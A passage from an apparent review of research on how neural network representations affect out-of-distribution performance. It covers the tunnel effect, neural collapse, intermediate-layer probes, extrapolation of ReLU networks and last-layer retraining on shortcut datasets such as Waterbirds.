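| Going from 11 to 17 layers | 89 | 69 |

The number of classes also had a large effect. With 10,000 training images in total, the tunnel was much weaker with 100 classes than with 10. Adding more images per class changed little. The effect of the number of classes makes sense if layers discard whatever the labels do not require, because a network must preserve more distinctions to separate 100 classes than 10.

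Since $r$ compares a network only with its own best layer, it can overstate the damage. The six additional layers in the table lowered $r$ by 20 points. But Harun and colleagues also multiplied in-distribution accuracy by out-of-distribution accuracy, both measured as the amount above chance, and this product fell only from 0.28 to 0.25.

Harun and colleagues then examined eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Six had no tunnel, and the other two, both versions of ResNet-50, had a weak one. They conclude that the tunnel starts later when the training data are more varied, and that with enough variety there is no tunnel. If so, strong tunnels are mainly a problem when training data are narrow. They still matter because a specialized medical dataset may have just two classes, as does Camelyon17, where Galstyan and colleagues found signs of information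 loss.

The two groups also disagree about whether late layers learn anything specific to the task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a network on half of the classes in CIFAR-10 and then on the other half, saving a copy after each stage. Swapping the two copies' tunnels made no difference. When Harun and colleagues repeated this with 100 ImageNet classes, giving the first copy the second copy's tunnel lowered its accuracy on the first task from 64% to 38%. Late layers can therefore be specific to a task even where probes suggest that the classes are already nearly separable.

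### Reducing collapse, and a case in its favour

A correlation across layers is weak evidence that compression causes the loss, because deeper layers differ from earlier ones in many ways. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) first report that, across the layers of one network, stronger collapse correlated with lower accuracy on new classes ($R = -0.60$) but better detection of images that belong to no known class ($R = 0.77$). Collapse packs each class into a tight cluster and leaves empty space between clusters, so an image that falls outside all of them is easier to detect.

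They then changed the amount of collapse directly. During training they added a penalty to the output of the main part of the network, the encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \|\bar z_n - \bar z_i\|.$$

Here $\bar z_n$ is the representation of the $n$-th image in a batch of $N$, scaled to length 1. The penalty grows without limit as two images approach the same representation, so training keeps them apart. Harun and colleagues added layers after the encoder that encourage collapse. They use the encoder's output to learn new classes, and the later layers to recognize known classes and detect unfamiliar images. They report good results on both tasks with several architectures. Because they intervened on the representation, their results are better evidence that less collapse helps on new classes than the correlation is. Still, the penalty pushes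 apart images of different classes as well as images of the same class, so the benefit may not come only from preserving variation within classes.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) view collapse more favourably in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. Their analysis divides the variation within two classes by the squared distance between the class means. If this ratio is also small for new classes, each new class forms a tight cluster far from the others, and a few labelled examples are enough to locate its centre. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) summarizes their theoretical result that, with enough training classes and enough examples of each, collapse on those classes leads to small errors on new classes, even with few labelled examples of the new ones.

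This result can be reconciled with the tunnel effect because it requires many training classes, the same condition under which Harun and colleagues found weak tunnels. A network can learn to tell vehicles from animals without forming separate clusters for trucks and buses. The amount of labelled data may also matter. Tight clusters are most useful when there are few labelled examples, whereas a probe trained on a whole dataset can use finer details if the representation has kept them.

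### Classifiers on intermediate layers

In these transfer experiments, "out-of-distribution" meant new classes. A tumour classifier at a new hospital has to recognize the same classes in different images, and its last layer might still be the best one for that. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this on nine datasets with published networks. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on each layer, so the classifier's predictions didn't use any later layers. They trained the classifiers on labelled examples of the shifted data in one version of the experiment and only on in-distribution data in the other.

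With plenty of labelled shifted data, linear classifiers trained on the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat those trained on the last layer by 16.8 percentage points on coloured digits, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. For vision transformers, the differences on the same three datasets were only 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. Choosing the best of several intermediate layers slightly favours them, so differences of about a point mean little. The large gap on coloured digits is good evidence that the ResNet loses information, at least information that a linear classifier can use. Uselis and Oh found similar results with nonlinear classifiers and when they controlled for layer size.

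The gains were larger when the classifiers learned only from in-distribution data and the shift changed the proportions of groups. These are worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds and two datasets of celebrity portraits:

| Dataset | Last layer | Best intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

On Waterbirds, however, the last layer retained practically all the information needed, so information loss does not explain these gains. With labelled shifted data, a classifier on the last layer reached 93.9% and one on the layer before it 94.0%. With only in-distribution data, the figures were 79.4% and 86.7%, because the classifier on the last layer used the available information badly. In terms of the three claims about representations, this is misreading or misalignment. A better result from an intermediate layer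 therefore does not by itself show that later layers lost information.

Uselis and Oh suggest that intermediate layers do better because they are less sensitive to the shift. For each group, such as blond men, they compared the distance between training and test images with the distance among training images alone. For rare groups, the two distances differed much more at the last layer than at intermediate ones. But the training and test images belong to the same group, so the measure mostly reflects how differently a layer represents seen and unseen images of the same kind. The result better fits another of their suggestions, that the last layers memorize the few training examples of rare groups. If so, part of the failure is overfitting within those groups.

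The method also needs some shifted data even when the classifiers aren't trained on any, because Uselis and Oh chose the layer using labelled shifted examples. The best layer varied across datasets. On two sets of unusual ImageNet pictures, the average gain was less than one point, so using an intermediate layer doesn't help substantially under every shift.

### A proof about training on one environment

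In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that some information loss is inevitable when all the training data come from one environment, such as a collection of X-rays. Whatever marks an image as an X-ray is the same throughout the collection, so it cannot help distinguish one disease from another. They prove that an ideally compressed representation contains no information about such features.

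The proof divides the input into two independent parts, $x_d$, which identifies the environment, and $x_y$, which determines the label $y$. The representation $z$ is a function of the input and must preserve everything needed to predict $y$. Training is assumed to minimize

$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y),$$

where the mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the amount that $a$ reveals about $b$, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction counts relative to compression. Since $z$ is a function of $x$, the first term equals the entropy $H(z)$, the total amount of information in $z$. The second term is the same for every $z$ that preserves the label, so the best such $z$ has the lowest entropy. A representation that determines $y$ has the entropy

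$$H(z) = H(y) + H(z \mid y),$$

which is lowest when $z$ contains the label and nothing else. The label depends only on $x_y$, which is independent of $x_d$, so $I(x_d; z) = 0$.

The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. Under them, the network keeps only the label and discards all other information, including the features of the environment and the size and position of a tumour. Ordinary training minimizes prediction error and has no explicit term for $I(x;z)$. Yang and colleagues accept that complete compression may not occur in practice and extend the argument to partial compression.

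The theorem also does not determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar images, because the mutual information is defined over the training distribution. For example, a representation could equal the diagnosis for every X-ray and take a special value, "not an X-ray", for everything else. On the training data it contains only the label, so it satisfies the theorem, yet it would identify every image that is not an X-ray. The theorem shows that training gives a network no reason to learn this special value, but it does not rule out that the network can respond to such images.

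Yang and colleagues tested how well networks trained on one environment could detect images from others. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on images of colon tissue and set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. A detector based on the network's confidence also accepted 53% of unrelated images, such as handwritten digits and landscapes. A detector based on distances in the same network's representation accepted only 13%, so the network kept a good deal of information that the confidence score did not reflect. A detector using the representation of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide variety of images, accepted 0.0%. But DINOv2's representation was worse for detecting tissue classes that were missing from the training data: it accepted 67% of those images, while the fine-tuned network's accepted 40%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure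 mutual information directly.

These tests measure the detection of foreign images, not the accuracy of diagnoses. Losing information about the environment can even improve accuracy, as it did in Galstyan and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits.

### Predicting transfer from the shape of the representation

If excessive compression harms performance on other data, we might be able to predict the harm from the training distribution alone. Chou and colleagues looked for predictors of this kind, which they call markers by analogy with medical markers such as blood pressure. Their main markers describe the cloud of points that each class's images form in the representation.

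They start from how easily a linear rule can separate the clouds. Project the representation onto a random space with fewer dimensions, and let $N_{\text{crit}}$ be the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain separable at least half the time. A small $N_{\text{crit}}$ means that the classes are easy to separate. For $P$ classes,

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

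The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions in which the images of a class vary, counting only variation that matters for separating classes. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the size of this variation relative to the distance of the clouds' centres from the origin. The effective utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has squeezed the clouds without making them much easier to separate. It approaches 0 if the clouds shrink to points, as in complete neural collapse.

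Chou and colleagues found that low dimension and low utility predict poor transfer to new classes. Yet according to the formula, low dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. For example, they compared two versions of RegNet_Y (8GF) from the PyTorch software library. The older version has $D_{\text{eff}} = 10.32$ and $\Psi_{\text{eff}} = 0.926$, and the newer one has 8.61 and 0.903. With two classes and an invented radius of 1 for both versions, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is about 11.1 for the older version and 9.5 for the newer one. The newer version is also more accurate on ImageNet, at 81.7% versus 79.3%. But when Chou and colleagues trained linear probes to identify types of aircraft, accuracy was about 44% with the older version and about 28% with the newer one.

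Chou and colleagues had found the pattern in networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. For each architecture and optimizer, they combined four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks had more than 99% accuracy on the training images and 88–95% on test images. They then froze the networks and trained probes on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Probe accuracy varied widely, and in-distribution accuracy predicted it only weakly and inconsistently. Effective dimension and utility were strong predictors across architectures, optimizers and network sizes. The degree of neural collapse and the numerical rank, the measure from the tunnel studies, were less consistent predictors. The markers are only useful for comparing networks that have learned their task about equally well, because untrained networks also have a very high dimension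 but generalize poorly.

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures that PyTorch offers in two versions pretrained on ImageNet, the newer of which is always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that the version with the higher dimension and utility would transfer better, and made no prediction if the differences were too small or pointed in opposite directions, which left 14 architectures. On nine other datasets, from flowers to skin lesions, 92 of the 126 predictions (73%) were correct. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. That figure appears to cover all 20 architectures, and on the same 126 comparisons it would be about a third.

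Much of this success comes from a general difference between old and new versions. The markers favoured the older version for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), and the markers did better than that only because of one architecture, WideResNet. Nobody could have known that rule in advance, and it does not explain the results on CIFAR-10. But the 126 comparisons are not independent, and eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family, RegNet.

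The choice of geometric marker also mattered little in this test. Other measures, including the degree of neural collapse, and combinations of them gave the correct answer in 62–76% of cases, and some slightly outperformed the main pair.

Large vision transformers were the clearest exceptions. Only one of nine predictions was correct for the largest, ViT-H/14, and four of nine were correct for ViT-L/16. The two versions of each network had the same pretraining on other images but differed, unusually, in how much of the network was then trained on ImageNet. In the first version it was only the final layer, and in the second it was the whole network. The second version had lower dimension and utility, but for ViT-H/14 it reached 69.8% on photographs of plant and animal species, compared with 59.6% for the first.

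The markers don't predict every kind of out-of-distribution performance either. They apply to new classes, for which researchers train a new final layer. When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the original classes, without retraining, in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor, though not a fully reliable one. This is consistent with the "accuracy on the line" correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

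The evidence is also correlational. Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and utility as signs that a network relies on a few overspecialized features, much as in shortcut learning, but they did not identify those features or change the geometry to see whether transfer improved. A third factor could cause both the geometry and the poor transfer. For example, they list label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence, among the changes that often raise the newer versions' accuracy. Harun and colleagues (2025) note that label smoothing also strengthens neural collapse. The newer training methods might therefore have compressed the representations and separately harmed transfer. One could test this by training pairs of networks with the same method, penalizing compression in only one of each pair, and comparing how well they transfer.

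## What networks do with inputs far from their training data

A network can fail on inputs outside the range of its training data even if that data contained no shortcut feature. Predicting the right output for such inputs is called extrapolation. Depending on the architecture and the kind of input, a network's output may keep growing linearly or approach a constant.

### Straight lines beyond the data

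Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the input is a single number $x$, a unit in the first hidden layer computes $\max(0, wx + b)$. As $x$ grows, $wx + b$ changes sign at most once, and after that the unit's output is either zero or a linear function of $x$. The layer has finitely many units, so beyond some point no unit's $wx + b$ changes sign again, and the weighted sum of their outputs is linear. The next layer then receives linear inputs, so the same argument applies to it. For inputs with many dimensions, the argument holds along any straight line.

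This shows that the output eventually becomes linear, but not how soon. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved a rate for extremely wide two-layer networks. Along any line from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the gap between them shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin. In the paper's experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line fitted the outputs outside the training range with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

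Suppose a network has learned $x^2$ almost perfectly on $[-1, 1]$. At $x = 1$, $x^2$ has value 1 and slope 2. If the network continues with that slope beyond that point, its output is $2x - 1$, which gives 5 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 9. The error is $x^2 - (2x - 1) = (x - 1)^2$, so it is 4 at $x = 3$ and 81 at $x = 10$.

A new linear final layer would not help here. If all the hidden units switch inside the training range, each of them is linear in $x$ beyond $x = 1$. Any weighted sum of them is then also linear and cannot match $x^2$ there. In the error breakdown by Galstyan and colleagues, this would appear as information loss, even though the hidden layer still determines $x$.

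Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, the output grew linearly on both sides, reaching about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000. With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) states that sigmoid networks converge to a constant as they approach the border of the training data, but the true value at the border is 9, so this network's output must have kept rising well past it.

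Extrapolating linearly is correct if the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that very wide two-layer ReLU networks learn a linear target everywhere, given enough data and training inputs in every direction from the origin. When they restricted some dimensions of the training inputs to only positive or only negative values, the errors were much larger. They suggest that shortcuts do harm for a similar reason. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, the training data lacks some combinations of features.

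Layer norm, a common network component, prevents outputs from growing without limit. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying an input by 1,000 hardly changes what later layers receive. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded for every input. They also trained ordinary networks on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, $R^2$ was 0.50 with a layer norm and 0.31 without, although the networks did about equally well on small proteins. They acknowledge that bounded outputs can still be wrong. For example, far enough from the training data, a bounded output fits $x^2$ worse than a straight line does.

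### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs often moved towards the best constant guess, the single answer that minimizes the average training loss if the network ignores the input:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i).$$

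With squared error, $c^*$ is the average label. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the proportion of each class in the training data. If the $x^2$ network behaved like this, and its training inputs were spread evenly over $[-1, 1]$, its output at $x = 3$ would be near 1/3 instead of 5.

Kang and colleagues used eight training datasets:

| Training data | Less familiar data |
|---|---|
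| CIFAR-10 | The same kinds of images with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Artistic renditions and sketches |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS, living things | New subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS, non-living things | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Skin images | Images of patients from other countries |
| Faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces |
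| Amazon reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users |

The paper measures unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to $c^*$. The paper shows the size of this effect in graphs but gives no overall number. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others, because classifiers tend to be less confident on examples they get wrong, and this alone could bring their predictions closer to $c^*$.

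Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a value together with its variance, and the predicted variance grew as the inputs became less familiar. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero. That explanation would fit a classifier with equally common classes, where outputs near zero also produce equal probabilities, which is $c^*$.

The proposed mechanism starts inside a layer, which computes $Wh + b$ from the previous layer's activations $h$. After training, $W$ responds strongly to only a few directions, and the activations for training inputs lie mostly along them. Activations for unfamiliar inputs lie less along these directions, so $Wh$ is smaller. For example, in a hypothetical layer with $W = (2, 0)$ and $b = 5$, a training input with $h = (1, 0)$ gives $2 + 5 = 7$. An unfamiliar input with $h = (0.2, 0.98)$, which has almost the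 same length, gives $0.4 + 5 = 5.4$. Over several layers, the input's contribution keeps shrinking until the constant terms account for most of the output.

When Kang and colleagues set the input's contribution at a late layer to zero, the output was close to $c^*$, so the constant terms add up to roughly that value. Their theory only partly explains why. In a simplified network, the final constant depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches $c^*$ if those examples have the same class proportions as the whole training set, but they may not.

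Predictions do not always revert to $c^*$ on unfamiliar inputs. Digits deliberately altered to fool a classifier produced larger activations than ordinary digits, and predictions further from $c^*$. The network that estimated ages reverted when faces were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when random specks were added. Kang and colleagues suspect that it responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. Networks therefore seem to revert only when the unfamiliar input does not strongly activate features they have learned.

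These results are compatible with the linear growth that Xu and colleagues found. Their theorem applies to inputs that become ever larger along a line, whereas a rotated digit or a sketch has pixel values in the normal range. The same network could revert to a constant on sketches but produce huge outputs if every pixel value were multiplied by 1,000. Rocha and colleagues attribute reversion partly to normalization layers, but Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without any.

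*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related change in language models' activations. On average, the largest 10% of values in the last hidden state held a larger share of its total squared activation for harder mathematics problems, for multiple-choice questions with more wrong options and for longer texts. But this share stays the same if all activations shrink by the same factor, so measuring it does not test the mechanism that Kang and colleagues propose. Hard questions are also not necessarily far from the training data.

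### Failure or caution

Whether reverting to a constant is useful depends on what the constant is. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction of the reward for naming any given class is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. This is lower than the reward for abstaining, so a network that reverts to constant predictions will abstain. As the images became less familiar, these networks abstained more often and earned considerably more reward than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained. On familiar images, both kinds of network did about equally well.

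Developers can also choose how a language model responds by default to unfamiliar questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports experiments with Llama 2 7B. When the fine-tuning data gave the correct answer to every question, including unfamiliar ones, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When the data paired unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model instead gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar.

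Without such a choice, reversion can hide a failure. Suppose 5% of the training scans show a tumour. A network that reverts gives every unfamiliar scan a 5% chance of a tumour, so software that raises an alarm above 50% never raises one for these scans. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant output more dangerous in some respects than an absurdly large one, because it arouses less suspicion. Even a well-chosen default does not protect against the deliberately altered digits, which moved predictions away from the default.

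### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues see linear growth and reversion as the same failure, because the network does not compute the rule that produced the data in either case. By their criterion, a system generalizes to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses for that input is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that produced the data. "Representation" here means the form in which the system holds the rule, such as a formula, rather than a vector of activations. It is structurally equivalent to the mechanism if its parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism for every admissible input.

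The formula $x^2$ meets this condition, but a ReLU network's chain of line segments does not. A segment joining two points on the curve whose $x$-values differ by $h$ is off by up to $h^2/4$ between them. Adding units shortens the segments but never removes the error. The function $|x|$, however, consists of two straight lines, so a ReLU network trained on both sides of zero can continue it correctly at any distance.

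The same condition is meant to cover new symbols. If Alice is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Charlie, then Alice is a grandparent of Charlie, and this rule works for any names. Some systems instead learn a vector for each person, so that adding a "parent" vector to Alice's gives a vector close to Bob's. A person missing from the training data has no learned vector, so the system can't calculate that person's relations. In Rocha and colleagues' view, this system and the $x^2$ network fail for the same reason, which is that both contain numbers fitted to their training cases instead of the rule.

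The criterion also predicts where a mixed system will fail, because every fitted component limits the outputs that depend on it. Rocha and colleagues tested this on the function $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, with models that calculate $r$ exactly and pass it to a fitted network. The error was 0.046 at unseen angles, about the same as on familiar data. At unseen distances it was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks.

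Another experiment used the function $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, with training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points at 2.2 to 4. A search through formulas found the exact expression, while an ensemble of six networks failed. Because the sine repeats, the formula and the training range together determine the answers for 56.3% of the distant points. A detector based on distance would abstain on these points too, even though they are answerable. However, the formula search had sine among its building blocks, and it returned a wrong formula when sine was removed.

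Networks also do much better when given the right input features. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained networks on $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. The average error, relative to the average size of the true values, was 155.9% when the input was $x$ and 0.3% when it was the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. With the pair, the test inputs fall on the same circle as the training inputs, so the network no longer has to extrapolate. The right features are not always enough. In another test, models were trained on $x^2$ for $x$ in $[1, 2]$ and tested up to 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output makes this relation linear, but a neural network using the logarithms still had an error of 83.3%, compared with 3.2% for linear regression.

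The training data may not reveal which features are right. Aguilar and colleagues consider two candidate functions whose root-mean-square difference on the training range is $\varepsilon$. They prove that, with $n$ examples and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no test on those examples can guarantee a probability above $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon / 2\sigma)$ of identifying the true function, whichever of the two it is. Here $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, this limit is about 60%, slightly better than tossing a coin. The formula search succeeded on data with practically no noise, where the right formula was easy to distinguish from the others.

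A network can also extrapolate correctly without having learned the right rule. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) points out that a network can ignore the coarsest part of its input code and output a shifted copy of what it learned in training. The copy is correct if the shift is a whole number of periods.

Taken literally, the criterion is too strong for most classification tasks. The frozen ResNet-50 that Galstyan and colleagues tested on tissue images was right on about 92% of images from a new hospital, yet nobody would say it contained the exact rule for what makes a tumour. Rocha and colleagues accept that a model can be highly accurate without meeting the criterion, but they deny that such a model stays correct however far the inputs are from its training data. They would consider their view refuted if a fitted system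 exactly matched a mechanism not made of straight pieces, even on shifts chosen to make the system fail, or if more data or larger models kept improving results on such mechanisms.

They also discuss two networks that do handle unfamiliar entities, ESBN and GraIL, and say that the designers of both built in the necessary structure. More generally, they argue that current systems are exact only where people have supplied the structure.

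In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict rows of zeros and ones in which each new cell is 1 if an odd number of three neighbouring cells are 1. The training loss never included the correct result for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. Changing any one cell of a pattern reverses the result, so guessing from the most similar patterns gives the wrong answer. The only clue was that a wrong prediction for the hidden pattern caused errors in later rows. In a short training run, 8 of 80 networks learned the hidden pattern. With longer training, 47 of 60 learned hidden patterns that had failed at first. Gray confirmed that two networks that got every hidden case right computed the rule itself.

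This is consistent with the criterion, because a ReLU network can represent this rule exactly on zeros and ones. But nobody had built the rule in, which counts against the claim that exactness has to come from people. Gray also trained transformers on chains of operators such as AND and OR, with one pair of operators left out. Replacing the operators' usual symbols with arbitrary letters did not reduce accuracy much on any of the four pairs tested. But the transformers had learned these letters during training, so the result does not show how they would handle an unseen symbol.

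## Evidence that the right features are present but misread

Replacing only a network's final layer is enough to fix many failures caused by shortcuts. Most of the evidence for this comes from a dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds. A new final layer cannot, however, make a ReLU network follow $x^2$ outside its training range.

### Waterbirds and final-layer retraining

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird. The two matching groups contain 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but get every mismatched one wrong.

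In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained all the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They then discarded the final layer, froze the rest, and trained a new final layer on a small subset of the validation data with equally many images from each group. To build this subset, they kept every image in the smallest group and drew the same number at random from each of the others. They trained the new layer ten times, with a different draw each time, and averaged the weights.

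They did the same for three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a person in a portrait is blond, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict how two sentences are related, and the shortcut is words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and the shortcut is whether it mentions a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with Group DRO for comparison. Group DRO trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the group with the highest loss, and it needs group labels for all the training data.

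| Dataset | Ordinary training | With a new final layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, a single new final layer on the old representation classified about 93% or more of every group correctly. The representation therefore still contained the information needed to identify the birds, and it arranged mismatched images similarly enough to the others that they did not need a separate final layer. The remaining explanation is that the original final layer misread the representation. Replacing that layer lowered average accuracy, with groups weighted as in the training data, from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue on the training distribution.

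Like any linear probe, the new final layer might rely on information that the original network never used. Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues avoids this objection by keeping the original final layer. They trained a network on images in which every background matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test images, but 94% when the same kinds of birds appeared on a plain grey background. The network was already using the bird's features, but the background outweighed them when the two conflicted. They also found that the score for an image was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. If a duck adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the total is -1 and the network classifies the duck as a landbird.

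In small networks trained on strings of bits, Qiu and colleagues found that some neurons responded mainly to the shortcut's bits and others mainly to the core feature's bits. When the shortcut was strong, the shortcut neurons kept their weights even after the networks had learned the core feature. Retraining the final layer on balanced data helped mainly by reducing the weight on the shortcut neurons.

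Retraining the final layer is not always enough. One example is the images that pair a digit with a car or truck, on which networks had ignored the vehicle completely. Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the vehicle from the representation almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, but not when it always matched. Retraining the final layer also only partly corrected a reliance on texture. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

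### Reading the representation without balanced data

Building a balanced set requires knowing what the shortcut is and labeling the examples accordingly. But other researchers had reported that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They first suspected neural collapse, but found no strong sign of it on the four datasets above, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

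They then varied the balance of the training set and the held-out set separately, from one minority example per 20 majority examples to equal numbers. Retraining brought clear gains only when the held-out set was better balanced. The retrained model also performed about as well as a whole network trained on data with the held-out set's balance, especially on CivilComments. This fits the misreading explanation well, because the outcome depended largely on the data used to retrain the final layer.

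Some methods balance the data without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, which Hill and colleagues examine, weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p}$ (apart from a correction for class size), where $p$ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, a duck in a forest with $p = 0.05$ counts about 37 times as much as a duck on a lake with $p = 0.95$. An ordinary picture with the wrong label also gains weight, because the network assigns that label a low probability.

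Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, left the data unbalanced between groups and changed the scale of the representation instead. Training a linear classifier usually favours small weights. Suppose the background appears in the representation as ±5 and the bird as ±1. A margin of 1 then requires a weight of 0.2 on the background or 1 on the bird. If the penalty is the squared weight, it is 0.04 for the background and 1 for the bird, so using the background incurs a penalty 25 times smaller. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1.

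On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. This is unusually direct evidence of misreading, because whitening only rescales and rotates the representation. The same linear classifiers are available before and after, and only which one training produces changes. Whitening also improved results significantly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. The method helps only if the shortcut varies more than the core feature, and Holstege and colleagues suspect that this isn't true of MultiNLI's shortcut, negation words, which a classifier may even need to judge how two sentences are related.

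The benefits of last-layer retraining are less certain in medicine. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on realistic medical data. It could improve performance on the worst group, but the classifier remained susceptible to shortcuts.

### What specialized training and pretraining contribute

Group DRO trains the entire network, so its success might come from better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by giving every network a new final layer trained on balanced data. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no specialized method still beat ordinary training by more than one or two points,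 so the specialized methods had mostly learned to weight the features better. The new final layer also did not improve the best group DRO networks, whose original final layers were evidently close to the best possible.

But ordinary training on Waterbirds contributed little to these features. When Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds and fitted only a final layer, it reached 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. A larger network, ConvNeXt, reached 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it, and its pretraining data included many of the Waterbirds species as classes. A ResNet-50 without pretraining did not give competitive results. The Waterbirds result therefore mainly shows that ordinary training did not destroy bird features the network had learned in pretraining.

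On the other datasets, training did improve the features of every network they tested. On CelebA, networks without pretraining were also much closer to pretrained ones. Retraining the final layer did not always solve the problem, though. On the satellite images from WILDS, which have 62 classes, the best network still reached only 50.6% accuracy in the worst region. On chest X-rays, where the shortcut was a drain inserted to treat the condition, retraining often brought little improvement. Izmailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the original final layer already weighted the features correctly.

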